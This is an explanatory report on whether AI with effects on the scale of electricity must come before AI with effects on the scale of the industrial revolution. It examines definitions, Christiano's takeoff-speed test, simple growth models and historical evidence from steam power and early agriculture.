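# Must transformative AI come before radically transformative AI? The arguments and their consequences for policy priorities

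## Two levels of change from AI, and where the question came from

Transformative artificial intelligence (TAI) is AI that could change society as much as the most important past technologies did. Writers on AI policy have used the term for changes of two quite different sizes. Some mean a change like the one electricity brought, which spread into nearly every part of life until nobody could realistically go back to living without it. Others mean a change on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which changed the kind of civilisation people lived in. In 2019 Ross Gruetzemacher, then at Auburn University, and Jess Whittlestone, of the University of Cambridge, proposed keeping the name TAI for AI that brings the smaller change and using radically transformative AI (RTAI) for AI that brings the larger one. They then asked whether the smaller change has to come first.

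The answer matters in practice to people preparing for the effects of AI. If years of change on the scale of electricity come first, governments and researchers may be able to observe how AI affects society before larger changes arrive. If not, they will have to prepare without that experience.

### Karnofsky's definition and how readers took it

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving. When the organisation was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority, Karnofsky (2016) explained in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* what sort of AI it was worried about. He meant, roughly, AI that sets off a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He chose this threshold by asking what the most significant developments in history were and whether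 AI could compare with them. Those two revolutions came to mind because he believed both had permanently changed the nature of civilisation.

This leaves a lot to judgement, as Karnofsky admitted, so he added a longer definition that AI could meet in any of several ways:

- AI systems could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology, which then drives a transition of that size.
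- AI systems could do the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or earned more than half of its wages, unaided and at about the cost of hiring people.
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself become the main driver of the transition.

None of these requires a machine with the full range of human abilities, and Karnofsky intended this. The older term "artificial general intelligence" refers to a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can, whereas "transformative AI" is defined by its effect on the world. A system that was superb at a few sciences and useless at everything else could still count as transformative.

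Three years later, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, his colleague Luke Muehlhauser (2019) reported that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. He put part of the blame on talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which sounds like the same thing but usually means something much smaller. To show the scale he meant, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution dwarfs everything else on the chart, including the Black Death, the two world wars and the so-called second and third industrial revolutions. The second industrial revolution was roughly the age of electricity, so readers were picturing a change of about that size, far smaller than the one Open Philanthropy meant.

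### General purpose technologies, and what ranks above them

Economists class electricity as a general purpose technology. The idea goes back to *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992), which gave such technologies three properties: many industries use them as inputs, they have a lot of room to improve, and each improvement makes research and development in those industries more productive. As the technology improves, it therefore spreads and raises productivity across the economy. The paper's examples were the steam engine and the electric motor in the past, and semiconductors and computers at the time. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also thought markets would exploit these technologies badly, because makers and users innovate "too little, too late" when they deal with each other only through arm's-length sales.

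It isn't always clear which technologies count as general purpose. The historian Field objected that a felt-tipped pen has a general purpose too and hardly matters, while the cotton gin had one purpose and arguably mattered a great deal. In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey reply that the pen fails one of their six criteria because it has many close substitutes, and that their theory allows single-purpose technologies to have large effects. They concede that the boundary is a matter of degree. The electronic computer clearly wasn't a general purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, but when it became one is debatable. Dating the start of electricity-sized change from AI will be difficult for the same reason.

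The best numbers in this debate for ranking the industrial revolution above all of these come from *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, a 2017 personal project by Muehlhauser. On the estimates he used, world output per person (in 1990 international dollars) stayed between 90 and 200 from ancient times until 1800, then reached 300 by 1850, 679 by 1900 and 6,539 by 2000. Average life expectancy at birth may have changed by about five years over the whole pre-industrial era, and by 2000 it was about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak. The energy that people captured each day as food, fuel and raw materials rose slowly for millennia and then sharply just after 1800, though those estimates cover only the leading regions of East and West.

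For these figures, Muehlhauser found no usable long-run data on happiness or on how much people trusted each other, and his pre-industrial life expectancy line is a sketch of what historians seem to believe. He also assumed, for convenience, that the industrial revolution caused the break in the trends, while calling that assumption "quite plausibly wrong, and certainly hard to prove". The break is enormous whatever caused it, so the ranking of the industrial revolution looks safe enough. The agricultural revolution mostly happened before recorded history, so these charts can't show it. Its place beside the industrial revolution rests on a looser argument, that people went from hunting and gathering to living in large, settled civilisations.

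### From two levels to three

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone tried to clarify the word "transformative", which people were using for very different levels of change. Consultants wrote that AI was transforming finance. The AI researcher Andrew Ng said it would transform every industry, as electricity had. The governance scholar Allan Dafoe defined transformative AI (TAI) by "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", but gave no way to measure them. Karnofsky meant change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

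The first version of *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) had two levels of change: transformative AI (TAI) and, above it, radically transformative AI (RTAI). It compared technologies on three dimensions: generality (how many areas of life a change reaches), fundamentality (how deep it goes) and extremity (how large it is). Nuclear power was hard to place with only two levels. The paper classed it as a general purpose technology, alongside electricity, although its effects fall mostly on energy infrastructure and the military.

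Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone revised the paper up to 2021, and the final version was published in *Futures* in 2022 as *The transformative potential of artificial intelligence*. It describes three levels of change, all practically irreversible, meaning that once people have built a technology into key parts of society, there is no realistic way back. A world without electricity is physically possible, but so much of how people live and work now depends on electricity that no society is going to give it up. The changes differ in breadth, which the earlier version called generality, and in extremity, which is measured relative to the period. The final version no longer includes fundamentality as a criterion.

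| Level | What the change would be like | Historical comparison | AI that might bring it about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Practically irreversible, mainly in one domain such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Surveillance by facial recognition; drone swarms |
| TAI | Practically irreversible, and broad enough to affect most important aspects of life and society | Electricity; the internal combustion engine | Machine learning in use across most of society; large language models |
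| RTAI | As broad as TAI, and extreme enough to move key measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that can do essentially all economically relevant tasks, as one general intelligence or many separate services |

The examples in the last column are the authors' initial suggestions, which they invite people to dispute. They note that surveillance would have far wider effects than the table indicates if it led to a robust authoritarian state. They added language models to the list in the 2021 revision, in which they considered it plausible that TAI would arrive within a decade.

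Electricity is easy to classify as transformative but not radically transformative. It irreversibly changed almost everything about daily life, but it did not on its own shift the trends in long-run measures as the industrial revolution did. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone checked four of those measures (war-making capacity, output per person, extreme poverty and the share of people living in a democracy) and found that no single later wave of technology had shifted them all in that way. Nuclear weapons are narrowly transformative because they permanently changed how great powers weigh war with each other in 1945, but had most of their effect within that domain. The later version also classifies nuclear power as narrowly transformative, and no longer as a general purpose technology.

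Steam power is harder to classify. It is a textbook general purpose technology because the steam engine had many uses, which puts it on the same level as electricity. But the industrial revolution, the model for the level above, began when people put steam to work in factories and on railways. The authors treat steam as a candidate for a single technology that brought about radical change, but add that scholars disagree about this. They think changes of that size have historically come from clusters of technologies. AI might be an exception of a sort, since one underlying method has produced language processing, computer vision and robotics, which makes AI a cluster by itself.

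The definition of TAI has a weak spot. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone name a pervasive increase in economic productivity as a key indicator of TAI. But they take their definition of a general purpose technology from an earlier book by Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, and those same economists reject the idea that such a technology must produce such an increase. Bekar and colleagues define general purpose technologies by their technical characteristics and leave the effects on the whole economy open. They point out that only the early formal theories predicted an inevitable slowdown or surge in productivity, and that the theorists had designed them to do so. Flat productivity figures are therefore weak evidence that TAI hasn't arrived.

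The definitions are also based on potential, so an AI technology belongs to a level if it could lead to change of that size, even if it has not done so yet. The authors chose this wording so that people could use the terms before the change happens, but it means a system could count as RTAI while society still looked much as it did before.

### The question and the four shifts

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone asked whether people "should necessarily expect a period of TAI to precede the emergence of RTAI". In the 2019 version, they named four ways RTAI might arrive: a radical, a rapid, an accelerated or an incremental shift. They defined only the radical shift, in which RTAI emerges with no period of TAI before it. The other names suggest that the period of TAI is longer when the shift is more gradual, but they gave no lengths and no other way to tell a rapid shift from an accelerated one.

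In 2019 they called a radical shift "very unlikely", a judgement they left out of the later version. There they still make a short historical argument about how the agricultural and industrial revolutions began, but they allow that a sudden jump in technology could bring radically transformative effects without smaller ones first as a warning. They describe the question as "currently underexplored" and want people to prepare for various ways RTAI might emerge.

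Anyone who cites the 2019 paper for the view that RTAI almost certainly won't come first is citing an opinion that its authors left out of the final published version. They dropped the estimate without reversing it, and they don't claim there that a radical shift is likely.

### A warning about the word "transformative"

Many writers never adopted the distinction. What Karnofsky called TAI is RTAI in this report, and economists still use "TAI" for that larger change. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) both quote his definition, and both define TAI as AI that lets machines perform every economically valuable task better than humans. The 2026 paper's statement that such a transformation "has not occurred yet" therefore refers to RTAI. It leaves open whether AI has begun to have effects as large as electricity's, although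 the paper also describes AI's economic effects outside a few narrow uses as disappointing so far.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) discusses both levels of change without distinguishing them. Under a single heading, it presents AI as a general purpose technology and as a parallel to the Industrial Revolution, listing mechanisation and electrification together as precedents.

Confusing the two levels does the most damage when people read forecasts. Open Philanthropy put the chance of TAI by 2036 at 10% or more. A reader who took TAI to mean change on the scale of electricity would find that number rather cautious, but it was a forecast of RTAI. It was also a forecast of when such AI would exist, not when its effects would be felt. Muehlhauser explained that the effects might only be more or less locked in by then, much as the industrial revolution's eventual impact may have been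 all but guaranteed by 1810, when most of it had yet to happen.

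## What it means for one period to come before the other

In *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, the original version of their paper, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) asked whether people should necessarily expect TAI before RTAI. The question can mean several things, and the definitions alone settle one of them. Under the final definitions, RTAI must meet every condition for TAI plus one more, so anything that counts as RTAI also counts as TAI. This follows from the wording and is not evidence about what will happen.

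The open question is whether there will be a precursor period, meaning years or at least months in which AI has effects on the scale of TAI but not yet of RTAI.

Saying that one change comes before another is also a weaker claim than saying that it causes the other. In the later version of their paper, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone ask whether lower levels of change "precede or directly lead to" higher ones. For example, language models could transform office work for a decade before an unrelated line of research produced RTAI. The smaller change would then come first without causing the larger one, and managing it well might do little to make the larger one go better.

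### Capability, deployment and impact

The answer also depends on whether "before" refers to capability (AI systems with certain abilities), deployment (wide use of those systems), or impact (the changes in society that their use causes). In 2019 Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone defined both levels by the change that AI actually causes, so a powerful system that nobody had used would have counted as neither. Their final definitions are based on AI's potential to cause change, so such a system might count as both before anyone used it.

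These senses are easy to confuse. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) discusses Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about the development of advanced AI. The paper explains TAI and RTAI as degrees of change in society, but it uses RTAI for the most advanced level of the game's technology tree, which is a matter of capability. It also links TAI with what generative AI was beginning to show in 2024. A reader could accept that link as a statement about what the systems could do and still deny that they had changed daily life as much as electricity did.

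Tom Davidson draws the distinction most clearly in his *Takeoff speeds report*. Writers on AI use "takeoff" for the transition from AI with modest influence on the world to AI with overwhelming influence, and Davidson measures its speed in two ways. Capabilities takeoff speed is how quickly AI systems improve as they approach and surpass human intelligence. Impact takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from having a significant effect on the world to having a transformative one. He would count an extra $5 trillion a year of world output as a significant economic effect. He uses "transformative" in Karnofsky's sense, and one sign of it would be economic growth about ten times faster than before.

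Davidson expects a fast capabilities takeoff to make a fast impact takeoff more likely, but either can happen without the other. For example, a laboratory might build a system capable of TAI and, three years later, one capable of RTAI. If most firms need five years to reorganise around the older system, while the newer one needs so little adaptation that it spreads within a year, society will experience both changes at almost the same time even though the capabilities arrived three years apart.

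Suppose a laboratory reaches RTAI in a single step, but regulation and scarce equipment then limit its use for thirty years. There would be no precursor period in capability, but society might still spend a decade or two with changes about as large as electricity's before the larger changes arrived.

Even a measure of capability can depend partly on how easily AI could be deployed. Davidson mostly tracks the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that adapting the work to AI would be profitable, and that organisations could finish adapting within a year if they made it a priority. His slides for the talk *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* give a median of about three years for this interval, with an aggressive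 case of half a year and a conservative case of 16 years. The model behind these numbers assumes no lag between developing AI and deploying it, so they are little help in estimating how long society would feel the smaller change before the larger one.

AI may also transform some domains before others. *The first type of transformative AI?* (Forethought, 2025) lists economic, scientific, epistemic and political changes, any of which might come first. In one hypothetical path, a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects on the world until a breakthrough sets off very fast improvement. In another, AI first changes how people find information and make decisions, and more independent systems arrive later. For much of that second path, public life might change a great deal while the economy looked ordinary. An economist and a political scientist could then disagree about whether TAI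 came first, and both could be right about their own domain.

### Necessarily, probably, and for long enough to matter

The claim that TAI must *necessarily* come first is false if there is even one possible sequence of events in which it doesn't. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone describe one, in which researchers in a secret programme have a single innovative idea, develop it and suddenly deploy it. Unless somebody can show that this is impossible, the claim fails, and the remaining disagreement is over what will *probably* happen.

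The claim that transformative AI will come before radically transformative AI needs a minimum time between the two, because without one it is almost certain to be true. The AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point in a 2021 written discussion with Christiano. In response to the idea that very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI, he asked whether there was an almost critical nuclear pile before physicists built the first critical one in Chicago. His answer was "Yes, one hour earlier." Somebody looking back can nearly always find a precursor like that, but it would not have helped anyone plan ahead.

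How much time is enough depends on what people want to do with it. A year might be plenty for a good safety experiment but very short for negotiating and ratifying a treaty. Davidson cares about takeoff speed partly because it affects how long researchers will have to work on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but aren't yet dangerous, and how far AI will spread around the world before one actor can get decisively ahead.

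### Christiano's test

In 2018 Paul Christiano, who works on getting AI systems to do what people intend, proposed a test that defines "before" and "long enough" numerically. He suggested calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. If the intervals could overlap, a one-year doubling would normally be enough to pass the test, since output would also double over the four years containing it. He also proposed a parallel version, with an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. He expected a slow takeoff because he thought that AI somewhat weaker than the most powerful kind would already speed up growth a great deal.

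Doubling in four years takes growth of about 18.9% a year. For comparison, the International Monetary Fund forecast in October 2026 that the world economy would grow 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, as reported in Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026).

Two invented paths illustrate the test. In the first, annual growth is 3, 6, 12, 20, 25, 30, 60 and then 100%. From the third year through the sixth, output grows by a factor of 1.12 × 1.20 × 1.25 × 1.30, or about 2.18. This path passes because a four-year doubling is complete by the end of year six, before the one-year doubling in year eight. In the second, annual growth is 3, 3, 4, 6, 10, 25 and then 100%. This path fails because output grows by a factor of only about 1.52 in the four years before the one-year doubling.

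The failing path is still a long way from a radical shift. It includes a year of 10% growth and another of 25%, whereas by Davidson's figures the world economy last grew by more than 5% in 2006. People would surely notice growth that fast. The test sets a cutoff within a range of possible speeds, and some paths that fail it include a year or two of very visible change.

The test's threshold also doesn't match the line between TAI and RTAI. Electricity never brought world growth anywhere near 18.9%. In the historical series that Davidson uses, the shortest doubling time for world output is 15 years, ending in 1977, or a little under 5% growth a year. AI could spend decades changing life as much as electricity did, with growth at 4%, and the world could still fail the test when something much bigger arrived. Growth of 18.9% is about six times the current rate and might already belong to the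 RTAI period. Passing the test would therefore show that growth had built up over several years, but not that the build-up was at the level of TAI, and failing it wouldn't show that TAI had been missing.

Davidson restates the test as a ratio between successive doubling times. If world output takes 24 years to double, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He calls a ratio of 4 or more a fast takeoff and ratios of 2 or less a slow one. His best guess is that a couple of ratios will be 3 or 4 and later ones will settle slightly below 2, but he sees more than a 20% chance of a ratio above 8.

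A ratio of four would be unusual but may have precedents. Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, searched historical estimates for any doubling that was not preceded by another taking at most four times as long. He found two apparent cases, both between 10,000 BC and 3,000 BC, and the records for the earlier one are sparse.

The test can also miss the most important developments. Davidson points out that economic figures lag behind capabilities, so dangerous systems might exist long before growth figures change. The point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk, could come while output is still on trend.

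### How smooth progress can look sudden

A world can fail Christiano's test without any jump in the technology, because slow and steady technical progress can still look fast in the output figures. The forum post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes this argument by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. If the AI part is small and grows much faster than the rest, it hardly affects total output until shortly before it dominates.

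The post makes the case with sketched curves, to which this report adds a numerical illustration. Suppose the rest of the economy stays fixed at 1 while the AI sector, of size *a*, grows smoothly by a factor *k* every year. Over one year, total output goes from 1 + *a* to 1 + *ka*. It doubles when 1 + *ka* = 2(1 + *a*), so the first one-year doubling starts when the AI sector reaches 1/(*k* − 2). If *k* is 2 or less, total output never doubles in a year, because the AI sector at most doubles and the rest of the economy doesn't grow.

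Growth in this model always accelerates, so we only need to check the last four years before the one-year doubling starts. Output was 1 + *a*/*k*⁴ at the start of those years and 1 + *a* at the end, and the economy passes if the second figure is at least twice the first. Substituting 1/(*k* − 2) for *a* reduces this condition to *k* ≤ 3 − 2/*k*⁴, which holds for *k* up to about 2.97. The economy therefore passes only if *k*, the AI sector's yearly growth factor, is between 2 and about 2.97.

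| Yearly growth factor of the AI sector | Size of the AI sector when the first one-year doubling starts (rest of the economy = 1) | Growth in total output over the four years before | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 185% | Pass |
| 2.9 | 1.11 | 108% | Pass |
| 3 | 1 | 98% | Narrow fail |
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% | Fail |
| 10 | 0.125 | 12.5% | Fail |

If the AI sector grows tenfold every year, total output goes from 1.125 to 2.25 in a single year. Output had grown by 12.5% over the previous four years, about as much as the world economy grows in four years at an ordinary 3% a year. Nearly all of that growth came at the end, with yearly rates of roughly 0.1%, 1% and 11% just before the doubling. An economist tracking only total output would have had one unusual year of warning, even though the AI sector had been growing at the same rate all along.

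The Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* has a similar thought experiment about ability instead of money. An AI's effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, but people can measure it only vaguely. It would be about 24 after five years, 73 after six and 219 after seven. Although the growth rate never changes, the AI goes from well below the human average to far above the human range in about two years.

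*The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026) puts OpenAI's revenue growth in 2025 at around 200–300% and Anthropic's at around 800%, or factors of 3 to 4 and 9. These figures give a rough idea of real growth factors, and all of them would fail in the simple model. But a company can grow by taking customers from its rivals, and revenue is an imperfect guide to what AI adds to output. The model also requires the factor to hold until AI is a large part of the world economy, which is much harder than growing quickly from a small base.

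### What the simple model leaves out

Some of the omissions are easy to fix. If the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year instead of standing still, the upper limit for a pass rises from about 2.97 to about 3.2. A long reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* uses the same kind of addition and also arrives at a boundary of about three. Christiano evidently wrote the reply, since its writer treats the original test as his own. He thought at the time that the economic output of AI was growing faster than that, but he expected several things to make takeoff considerably slower than simple addition suggests.

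The most important of these is complementarity, meaning that people and AI systems produce more together than they would in total if they worked separately. An AI that drafts contracts makes a lawyer more productive, so AI raises total output earlier than the size of the AI sector would suggest. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 30% chance that one form of complementarity, related to the length of tasks AI can handle, would be enough on its own to produce an unambiguously slow takeoff. Another commenter thought complementarity was weak enough to ignore, but said they would consider slow takeoff likely if they changed their mind about this. The forecast therefore depends on how strong complementarity is, and the simple model assumes there is none, since it just adds the output of the two sectors together.

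The model also leaves out physical capital, such as machines, buildings and laboratories. Capital would grow more slowly than the supply of AI labour. AI research also needs new computers and large experimental training runs, so doubling the number of researchers wouldn't double the results. In the growth model behind Davidson's report, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold until technology improves or people build more physical capital. Rapid increases in investment also drove part of AI's recent growth, and such increases get harder to sustain once companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

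Other omissions have the opposite effect. The model holds the AI sector's growth factor constant, but it could rise if most AI systems worked on improving AI. Christiano notes that only a small minority of people do that work. AI labour could therefore noticeably speed up AI research once it is equivalent to millions of workers, long before it is equivalent to billions.

Whether one period comes before the other can also depend on how output is measured. Christiano thought it fairly likely that takeoff would be fast on some measures and plausible that it would be slow on others, depending mainly on how people value AI research relative to other mental work. A year's research might sell for very little yet be worth a great deal to anyone who knew what it would soon make possible. The same world could therefore fail the test if statisticians recorded the research's price but pass if they recorded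 its eventual value.

In that reply Christiano raised his probability that the world would fail the test from 30% to 40–50%. He put almost all of that probability on worlds close to the boundary, and gave less than 10% to much more abrupt scenarios. So even someone who thinks the world is about as likely to fail the test as to pass it can consider it unlikely that RTAI would arrive very suddenly.

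Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave estimates close to his. On Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018), 221 of them gave a pass a 57% chance in April 2025, and on the parallel question, Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), 45 forecasters gave 61%. But the 92 people who answered Kiely's *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2020) gave only a 43% chance of any four-year doubling before 2050. A pass requires a four-year doubling, so the numbers are hard to reconcile unless many forecasters expected it after 2050 or ignored the futures in which growth never speeds up that much. The groups also differ in size and probably in membership. The 57% is weak evidence about how takeoff will go.

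## What the agricultural and industrial revolutions show

The historical argument for expecting TAI before RTAI comes from Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone. They look at the two revolutions that define RTAI and find an important technology at the start of each. Their reasoning has three premises:

1. People domesticated plants before the agricultural revolution.
2. People had steam power before the industrial revolution.
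3. AI will follow the same pattern.

The conclusion is that TAI will probably come before RTAI.

Premises 1 and 2 are true but too weak to support the conclusion. The agricultural revolution consisted of farming, so it could hardly have begun before anyone had a crop to farm. For any great change, a historian can find an earlier invention it depended on. The conclusion requires a precursor period of decades or centuries in which crops or steam engines changed life about as much as electricity later did, before the larger change began.

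### How much steam did, and when

The economic historian Crafts estimated how much steam added to British productivity between 1760 and 1910 in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004). He used growth accounting, which divides the growth of output per worker among its sources. Steam could contribute through more steam equipment per worker and through improvements that let the equipment produce more power from the same resources.

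Crafts estimated the first by multiplying the growth of steam horsepower per worker by the share of national income that steam engines earned. He estimated the second by calculating how much users saved as steam power got cheaper. Between 1870 and 1910, for instance, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in 1900 prices. Britain had about 9.66 million steam horsepower in 1910, so the saving was about £37.7 million, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over forty years, that is roughly 0.05 percentage points of growth a year.

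He made separate estimates for railways and steamships and added everything up. The table gives the results in percentage points of growth a year.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

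James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Sixty years later, steam was still adding almost nothing to growth, and its contribution peaked about a century after the patent. The main problem was how much coal the engines used. Watt's engine burned about 12.5 pounds per horsepower-hour, down from 30 in earlier engines, but this was still too much for many users who could use a water wheel instead. High-pressure engines cut the figure to about 5 pounds by the middle of the 19th century. Steam did not catch up with water power in Britain until 1830, when each supplied 165,000 horsepower and steam engines made up about 1.5% of the country's capital stock.

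Productivity figures alone are weak evidence, but steam also wasn't widely used. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles accounted for almost half of all steam power, and farming and most services outside transport hardly used it. TAI has to affect most important aspects of life, and steam doesn't seem to have done that in any decade before 1830.

The estimates leave out spillovers, meaning benefits that the owners of steam engines didn't capture, such as gains from reorganising industries around a new source of power. Crafts thought these were negligible before 1850. Inventors had developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other forms of power, and Birmingham and Manchester had already grown into industrial centres with the help of canals. Spillovers were probably larger after 1850, so including them would push steam's main effect even later.

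The method also doesn't show how much slower Britain would have grown without steam, because investors would have put their money into something else. The economic historian Robert Fogel therefore argued that only the second kind of gain, from improvements in the technology, should count. Counting only that gain reduces steam's contribution in its best period, 1850 to 1870, from 0.41 points to 0.21.

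### Was steam a precursor or part of the revolution?

The answer depends on when the industrial revolution started. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone date it in Britain from the mid-18th to the mid-19th century. They also equate the first industrial revolution with two waves from a list of technological waves they reproduce: the switch to coal and steam power (1770 to 1800) and the use of steam in textiles and railways (1825 to 1850). By these dates, steam is part of the revolution, so its effects can't count as a separate period before it.

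They also use "industrial revolution" for something longer, the transition to self-sustaining economic growth. One could date the start of that transition to 1830 or later, long after the invention of steam power. For most of the intervening time, steam had few effects outside a handful of industries. The capability therefore came well before the radical change, with no period of broad impact in between. The equivalent for AI would be decades in which powerful systems existed and most people lived much as before.

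British growth built up gradually. According to Crafts, the economy grew by 0.6% a year from 1760 to 1780, 1.7% from 1780 to 1831 and 2.4% from 1831 to 1873. At those rates output would double in about 116, 41 and 29 years. This gives some support to the idea of a precursor period, but steam had little to do with the first acceleration. Crafts's figures imply that output per worker grew by a little under 0.4% a year between 1780 and 1831, and that steam contributed about a twentieth of that growth. In the mid-19th century its share was between a sixth and just over a third.

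If the industrial revolution had a precursor, it must have consisted largely of other developments, such as water power, canals and early textile machinery. This weakens the analogy, because smaller changes might likewise come before RTAI without AI causing them, and that would not be a period of TAI.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone concede in their later version that there is no consensus that any technology has caused such a change alone. Crafts writes that it is "surely misconceived" to base an account of Britain's 19th-century growth mainly on steam.

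### Why electricity did not have the same effect

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest studying why steam led to change on a different scale from electricity, hoping to learn when AI might do the same. This question is odder than it looks because growth accounts show that electricity added more to annual productivity growth than steam did, and did so sooner. Electricity's main boost to the American economy came about 40 years after the first commercial power stations, compared with a lag of about 80 years for Watt's engine.

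Computers and telecommunications also contributed more to productivity growth than steam did. They added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, half of the total. Adjusting computer prices for quality exaggerates the comparison, but Crafts roughly estimates that this accounts for less than 0.2 points. Even after subtracting that, their contribution exceeds steam's in its best two decades, yet hardly anyone considers the years from 1974 to 1990 comparable to the industrial revolution.

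So the size of steam's own contribution can't explain why the industrial revolution ranks so high. Crafts (2021) offers a better candidate explanation in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*. He argues that the essence of that revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention", which raised the long-run rate of technological progress, although productivity grew slowly at the time. On this account, steam was an early product of a society that was getting better at inventing things, and electricity was a later one.

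Timing probably matters too, since two technologies of equal power could be placed at different levels of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale because one came first. Long-run charts show the industrial revolution as a sharp bend because growth had been close to zero for millennia. Electricity arrived when growth was already under way. It may have prevented a slowdown, but on the same charts that looks like the existing trend continuing.

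If Crafts is right about the method of invention, the size of AI's ordinary economic effects may be a poor guide to how close RTAI is. He points out that AI could be the basis of another industrial revolution because it might raise the productivity of research and development. On his account, AI would not need to transform shops, schools and offices first.

### Farming and the oldest output figures

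Agriculture fits the historical argument somewhat better, though the dates are again awkward. Growing domesticated plants is farming, so if the agricultural revolution began with the first farms, the technology and the revolution started together. But if the revolution was the move to large, settled civilisations, it came thousands of years after farming began around 9000 BC. The time of early farming villages in between could reasonably count as an extremely long precursor period.

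Estimates of world output point the other way. In AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), Kokotajlo scaled Christiano's test up to centuries and millennia. These are the two apparent failures he found:

- Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, in 1,000 years, and had never before doubled in as few as 4,000.
- Output probably also doubled too abruptly between 10,000 and 4000 BC, in 6,000 years, with no record of an earlier doubling in 24,000. This second case coincides with the start of agriculture.

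The industrial revolution is not on the list because world output had been speeding up for long enough beforehand that no doubling was more than four times as fast as the previous one. By this measure, only the agricultural revolution came on suddenly.

The data are very poor. Nobody recorded world output in 4000 BC, so the figures are modern reconstructions. AI Impacts took them from a Wikipedia article, which drew most of them from the economist J. Bradford DeLong's 1998 estimates. For the older case, the researchers had to extrapolate. Output had taken about 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion and needed to grow by $1.8 billion to double, so at a steady pace a doubling would have taken around 45,000 years. That is well beyond the 24,000-year limit, but the estimate is based on very few numbers. The page also carries a warning from May 2020 that the spreadsheet behind the check was "temporarily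 wrong".

A third case nearly qualified. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 without having doubled in the previous 1,200 years. AI Impacts excluded this case because output had already doubled within an earlier 1,200-year period that ended in 1200. Output fell between 1100 and 1300. Slightly different guesses about medieval output might have made this a third case or removed the need to discuss it.

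Even with perfect figures, failing the test would not rule out a precursor period, such as the several thousand years of farming villages before the first cities.

### How much two cases can prove

Suppose that both revolutions did have a precursor period. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much this should count for. The rule assumes that, before seeing any cases, every underlying frequency from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the probability of success in the next trial is then

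(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

If both revolutions had a precursor period, the rule gives 3/4, or 75%. If only one did, it gives 50%, the same as with no trials at all. If neither did, it gives 25%. Given how little effect steam had before 1830, 50% is easier to defend than 75%, and in that case the two revolutions give no reason to lean either way. Even the 75% would fall to 60% with a single further case without a precursor.

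The rule also assumes that AI is another instance of the same process, which is premise 3. Little supports this beyond the analogy itself. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention nuclear weapons as a technology that transformed one domain but did not, at least directly, lead to broader transformation later. This example shows that smaller changes don't reliably grow into larger ones, but it leaves open whether larger ones need smaller ones first.

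Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, expects something like the pattern in premise 3, but for different reasons. He thinks AI is already beginning to emerge as a general purpose technology, and that such technologies usually transform economies, armies and politics gradually and unevenly. AI would become a "revolutionary technology", comparable to farming or industry, if it eventually replaced human labour in most domains. The evidence for gradual change here comes from general purpose technologies such as electricity and the computer, which provide more examples than revolutions do. But it shows only how ordinary general purpose technologies spread, and the dispute is over whether AI will behave like one for long.

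### Sudden jumps in other technologies

Two revolutions are a small sample, so a larger set of comparisons would be useful. RTAI could arrive without a precursor period if, for example, the technology jumped suddenly. AI Impacts tried to count how often technologies have made such jumps in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020).

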